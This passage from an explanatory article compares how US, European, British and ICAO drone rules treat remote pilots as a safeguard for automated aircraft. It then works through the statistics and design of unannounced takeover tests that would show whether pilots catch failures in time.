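Once the link breaks, the pilot cannot correct the fallback, so the designer has to show that it is acceptable on its own. When the link returns, the aircraft should keep following its stored plan until the pilot has seen its current state and deliberately taken over. Otherwise, a command left over from before the break could take effect during a landing.

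## Showing a regulator that the pilot is an effective safeguard

A company that relies on both an automatic fallback and a remote pilot has to persuade a regulator that each works. Aviation rules mostly require that someone be responsible for the flight and able to send a command. They rarely require the company to show how often that person sends the right command in time, which it can only find out by testing.

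### One person, one aircraft

Under section 107.35 of Part 107, the US rules for small drones, nobody may fly more than one uncrewed aircraft at a time, or serve as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one at a time. Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot in command the final authority over the flight and requires the pilot to be able to make the aircraft comply with the rules. The pilot must also ensure that the aircraft would pose no undue hazard if control were lost for any reason. A pilot can do this only by planning, for instance by keeping people out from under the route.

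The FAA can waive the one-aircraft limit, as it does for light shows and delivery fleets. Under section 107.200, the applicant must describe the operation and justify the claim that it can be conducted safely. The section doesn't set a success rate for the pilot or prescribe a test, so the quality of the evidence depends on the applicant and the FAA staff who review it.

Wing's Hummingbird had to pass a test in which the pilot overrides the aircraft's programming to resolve an unsafe condition. Such a test shows that the command works when a pilot gives it. If the pilot has been told to give the command, the test does not show whether a pilot would notice the unsafe condition unprompted.

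### The Part 108 proposal

On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final rule may differ from the proposal described here.

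The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that replace the remote pilot in command under the proposal. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither position requires an FAA pilot certificate.

A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the specific make and model within the past 12 months, according to a summary by the training company Pilot Institute. Staff could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and would need ten hours of continuous rest in every 24 and one day off a week.

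In five hours, a trainee coordinator would learn very little about emergencies unless an instructor staged them. If each aircraft needed rescuing once per 1,000 flight hours, a trainee who watched 20 aircraft for five hours would observe 100 flight hours and have about a 10% chance of seeing a rescue.

The proposal would also limit the coordinator's controls. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation of "simplified user interaction", which rules out sticks, yokes, throttles, rudder pedals and hobbyists' hand controllers. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing airspeed, altitude or heading. The proposal would therefore end hand flying but still allow contingency commands and route changes. A coordinator with a heading command would have more control than the UPS pilot, who could not steer around a helicopter.

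The manufacturer would set the number of aircraft per coordinator in its operating instructions. According to the fact sheet, the FAA would also individually evaluate each proposal to fly multiple drones. Manufacturers know how often their aircraft need help, but they know less about a customer's weather, routes and staffing, which determine how many aircraft need help at once. A ratio copied from the instructions would therefore be weak evidence without tests at the company that uses it. The proposal's cap of 100 active aircraft for a package delivery permit applies to the company's fleet, not to each coordinator.

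It is less clear whether every flight would need a coordinator. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's instructions do, which would mean the FAA could accept an aircraft that nobody monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the fact sheet, which says certificated operators (companies with larger or riskier operations) must have both positions. The final text will have to settle this, because a company cannot count a coordinator as a safeguard on a flight that doesn't have one.

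### Why the FAA relies on automation

In the passages DroneXL quotes, the FAA argues that the pilot's role has shrunk as aircraft have become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because nobody on board can take control. The FAA contrasts this with Part 107, under which small drones depend heavily on hand flying, so it makes sense to test what the individual pilot knows.

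The FAA therefore arrives at what it calls a corporate responsibility model, in which the operating company has to ensure that its aircraft, procedures and staff are safe. This change makes sense because the company decides how many drones a coordinator watches, how long the shift lasts and whether to launch before a storm. A coordinator who has 24 drones in the air when the storm arrives can't correct those decisions.

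But the industry's reliance on automation does not show that the automation is reliable enough. To address this, the proposal includes design requirements, such as redundant power and propulsion, and a flight test. DroneXL reports that the aircraft would have to fly for 150 hours without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the calculation explained below, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as one such failure every 50 hours. Evidence for a lower rate would have to come from the design requirements and the operating record of similar aircraft.

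### Objections to losing the human backstop

*FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the public comments by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that industry groups and many operators objected to the limits on control. They argued that the proposal removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground operations that depend on skilled pilots. Those operators could not carry on as before, because the proposal would also end new Part 107 waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight.

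The critics want to keep different things. The training company Drone U holds in *Part 108* that restricting manual control "contradicts safety fundamentals", but it would leave training to the operating companies and opposes a separate FAA certificate. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot role because it considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that falls short of established safety roles. At the very least, it wants more comprehensive training for coordinators. Pilots' unions and associations also criticised the lighter training requirements, according to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*.

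The objection to banning the joystick is weak for a delivery fleet with no camera feed, but much stronger for a single drone inspecting a power line close to its pilot, where a ban would remove an intervention that can work. Another article from DroneXL (2025) proposes keeping most of Part 108 and adding a category for low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who could use a standard controller or simple pre-programmed routes. That would fit the evidence better than one control scheme for every kind of flight.

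A pilot certificate shows that its holder once passed a test. If the test covers only regulations and basic aviation knowledge, as the Part 107 test does, passing it is weak evidence that the person would notice a failing drone in the seventh hour of a shift. An uncertificated coordinator who has passed realistic, unannounced tests may be the better safeguard. However, a certificate also gives its holder standing outside the company, which may make it easier to refuse a launch.

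The coordinator and the software may both be unable to help when a crewed aircraft does not broadcast its position. Under the proposal, drones would have right of way over such aircraft in some areas. DLA Piper reports objections that drones might detect these aircraft only partially, while the proposal would also bar the drones from broadcasting by ADS-B. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, argues that the proposal's safety margins and redundancy would protect crewed flights. Even if the right-of-way rule is sound, a company cannot list the coordinator as a safeguard against traffic that does not appear on the display.

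### The European and British method

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 defines the remote pilot of an aircraft that flies automatically as a person who monitors its course and remains able to intervene and change it at any time. If the aircraft is designed so that the pilot cannot intervene, the operation counts as autonomous. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes an exception for periods when the pilot loses that ability because of a broken link or an emergency procedure.

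For flights that carry more risk than ordinary drone use, companies usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS released version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has used its own version, UK SORA, since April 2025.

The applicant first estimates the risk to people on the ground, using the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below, and then estimates the risk of meeting other aircraft. Measures such as a parachute can lower the estimates. Together, the two estimates set a level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the applicant has to meet a list of safety objectives. Level IV corresponds to losing control of the operation less than about once in 10,000 flight hours.

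Several SORA objectives cover crew coordination, fitness for duty, protection against pilot errors and safe recovery from them. At the stricter levels, fitness for duty includes defined duty and rest times. SORA therefore treats the pilot as a possible source of failures as well as a safeguard.

Another objective requires a human factors evaluation of the control station. At the low level of assurance, the applicant can base the evaluation on inspection or analysis. The medium level requires demonstrations or simulations, and at the high level an independent party has to witness the evaluation. This comes closer than Part 107 to testing whether pilots can do the job. But the objective is about whether the interface suits the mission, and an applicant could satisfy it with a few rehearsed scenarios that don't show whether pilots would miss failures.

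SORA does not set a fixed number of aircraft per pilot. An applicant who wants one pilot to supervise several has to show that the station, procedures and staffing are suitable.

### ICAO's standards

ICAO's standards cover a narrower group of aircraft, mainly large ones flying internationally under instrument flight rules. They require a licensed remote pilot with a medical assessment, a certified aircraft and control station, and a link that meets set standards. The licensing provisions took effect in 2022, and ICAO set 26 November 2026 as the date most of the rest would apply. Member states then have to write the standards into national law.

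ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. Its 2015 manual on remotely piloted aircraft excludes both such aircraft and operations in which one control station manages several aircraft at once. A company that wants one pilot to supervise three cargo aircraft across a border will therefore find little in that manual to support its case.

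| Rules | What the person must be able to do | Workload and fitness | Several aircraft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 (US) | Direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules | No duty-hour limits | One per person without a waiver | In force |
| Part 108 (US) | Oversee flights and intervene if necessary, without hand flying | 14-hour day, 50-hour week | Ratio in the manufacturer's instructions; case-by-case evaluation | Final rule under review on 3 December 2026 |
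| SORA (EU and UK) | Intervene and change the course; recover safely from errors | Duty and rest times at stricter levels; evaluation of the control station | No fixed ratio | Version 2.5 adopted in 2025 |
| ICAO standards | Manage the flight as a licensed pilot | Licence and medical assessment | Outside the scope of the 2015 manual | Most due to apply from 26 November 2026 |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of failures that the pilot must resolve in time. A company that wants to count its pilots as a safeguard has to choose that figure itself and defend it.

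### Three hundred clean takeovers

Suppose a company tests its pilots n times and they succeed every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. The bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, after 300 takeovers without a failure, and about 10% after 30.

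A test that allows no failures also rejects many good crews. If the pilots' true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, they have only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The company can allow a few failures if it runs more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support "under 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
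|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The company has to choose a row before the first trial, or it could keep testing until it got a good result by chance. A crew with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a run of 300 trials without a failure, but if it attempts five runs, the chance of at least one without a failure rises to 22%. A regulator should therefore ask for the test plan in advance and for the results of every run, including any the company abandoned.

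Repeated trials with the same pilot are not fully independent, because a pilot who misunderstands one alert will probably misunderstand it again. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per pilot and ρ is the correlation between one pilot's results. With ρ at 0.1, ten pilots who each do 30 trials provide as much information as 77 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. A hundred pilots who each do three trials provide as much information as 250 independent trials, and the bound is 1.2%. The correction matters less if the ten pilots are the only people who will ever do the job, but most companies expect to hire more.

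### One unrescued flight in 10,000 hours

The pilot's failure rate becomes meaningful only when combined with how often the aircraft need rescuing. If the automation needs rescue once per 1,000 flight hours and the pilot succeeds nine times in ten, the rate of unrescued flights is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per flight hour

A company with 50 drones, each flying eight hours a day, accumulates 400 flight hours daily, so it would have an unrescued flight about every 25 days. Without the pilot, it would have one every two and a half days. Not all of these flights would hurt someone.

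SORA's level IV also begins at about this rate, if each unrescued flight counts as a loss of control. To show the rate directly, the company would need 30,000 flight hours without an unrescued flight. It would need far fewer if it separately showed how often aircraft need rescuing and how often the pilot fails to rescue them. With 3,000 flight hours in which no aircraft needed rescuing and 30 test takeovers without a failure, it could support each figure at 95% confidence and their product at no less than 90%.

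That shortcut depends on the tests resembling the failures that occur in service, because the nine-in-ten figure is an average over failures, and a pilot can do much more about some than others. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Failure that needs rescue | Cases per 10,000 flight hours | Pilot succeeds | Unrescued per 10,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing site becomes occupied | 5 | 99% | 0.05 |
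| Battery weaker than the software assumes | 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| Drift off the route with no alert | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Motor fails and the parachute does not open | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| All | 10 | 82% | 1.8 |

If the company tested only the occupied landing sites and weak batteries, it would measure a success rate of 97.5% and predict 0.25 unrescued flights per 10,000 hours, about one-seventh of the real rate. More training would hardly help, since most of the remaining risk comes from failures that the pilot cannot see or cannot affect. The company would do better to install a second position sensor and a more reliable parachute.

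Pilots can also cause losses by intervening unnecessarily. If they do this once per 500 flight hours, and 2% of those interventions end in a crash, they add one crash per 25,000 hours, or 0.4 per 10,000. A test that contains only real failures would not reveal these crashes.

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide how many trials each type of failure needs. Suppose it wants pilots to fail to rescue no more than one flight per million hours for each type. For a failure that occurs once per 1,000 hours, the pilots' failure rate must be no higher than 0.1%, which takes 3,000 trials without a pilot failure to show. For one that occurs once per 100,000 hours, the rate can be as high as 10%, and 30 such trials are enough. If the required number of trials is impractical, the company should make the failure rarer or have the aircraft respond automatically.

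### A test procedure

No regulator prescribes the following procedure. It combines the calculations above with the weaknesses of the published experiments.

1. **Write down the claim.** It should specify the aircraft, software version, control station, number of aircraft per pilot and longest shift.
2. **List the failures.** For each one, the company estimates how often it occurs and the time available. It assigns failures that leave the pilot too little time to the automation and claims no credit for the pilot there.
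3. **Define success.** The right command has to take effect before the time available runs out. For a weak battery, that might mean landing at a clear site with some energy left. A quick but useless command counts as a failure.
4. **Choose the pilots by lot.** The sample should come from everyone on the roster. If the company removes a slow pilot from the results, it has to remove that pilot from the roster too.
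5. **Inject faults without warning.** Pilots can consent to drills in general without knowing the dates. Most faults should come near the end of ordinary shifts, with some scattered earlier so that pilots do not learn when to expect them.
6. **Include common-cause failures.** Testers should simulate storms, frozen stations and lost satellites with the maximum number of aircraft in the air.
7. **Add harmless irregularities.** These show how often pilots intervene when they should leave the automation alone.
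8. **Count every case.** Missed failures, late responses and wrong commands all count against the pilot, whatever the average response time.

Under the proposed 14-hour duty day, a company could test its coordinators four hours into a shift and then schedule them to work all 14. A regulator can prevent this by limiting the approval to shifts no longer than the longest one the company tested.

The tester also has to avoid warning the pilot that a fault is coming. If an instructor stands behind the pilot or the supervisor falls silent at the same moment in every drill, the pilot gets a cue that would be missing in a real failure. Software can choose the time and type of fault so that nobody in the room knows them in advance.

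In trials of common-cause failures, where one event can endanger many drones, each event should count as a single trial. Suppose pilots go through 60 simulated storms with 24 drones each and save every drone. One late reaction to the weather could endanger all 24, so this counts as 60 successes. They support the claim that pilots fail in fewer than 5% of storms, though that limit would be somewhat higher if the same few pilots did all the trials. Counting each drone separately would give 1,440 successes and make the upper limit on the failure rate look like 0.2%.

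### What to measure with several aircraft

The NASA working group that Saephan and Sadler cite suggested that workload depends on the exceptions that need a person. An evaluation should therefore record exceptions per flight hour and how many occur at once, as well as the ratio of aircraft to pilots. Two companies with 30 aircraft per pilot could have very different exception figures.

The experiments on remote pilots suggest other measures to go with it.

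| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exceptions per flight hour, and the most at one time | Whether the pilot's work would exceed the time available |
| Share of failures resolved before the deadline, by type | Where the pilot is an effective safeguard |
| Share of failures never noticed | Silent failures and lapses that average response times leave out |
| Longest wait for an aircraft that needs help | Queues during common-cause failures |
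| Unnecessary interventions per flight hour | Harm that the pilot may add |
| Answers to checkable questions about an aircraft | Lost awareness that pilots' own ratings miss |

Pilots' own ratings of their workload and awareness can support these measures but not replace them. In NASA's wildfire simulation, such ratings did not show that pilots had overlooked failing batteries.

After approval, the company can compare its test results with what happens in service. The fact sheet on Part 108 lists events that companies would have to report to the FAA, including unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. It does not list interventions that ended normally, so companies would have to supply the number of those from their own logs.

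Trial results also no longer apply once the system changes. Amazon's MK30, for example, had a software update before its two crashes in December 2024. A company that changes the automation, the alerts or the number of aircraft per pilot has to repeat at least the trials that the change could affect, because the earlier 300 takeovers tested a different system.
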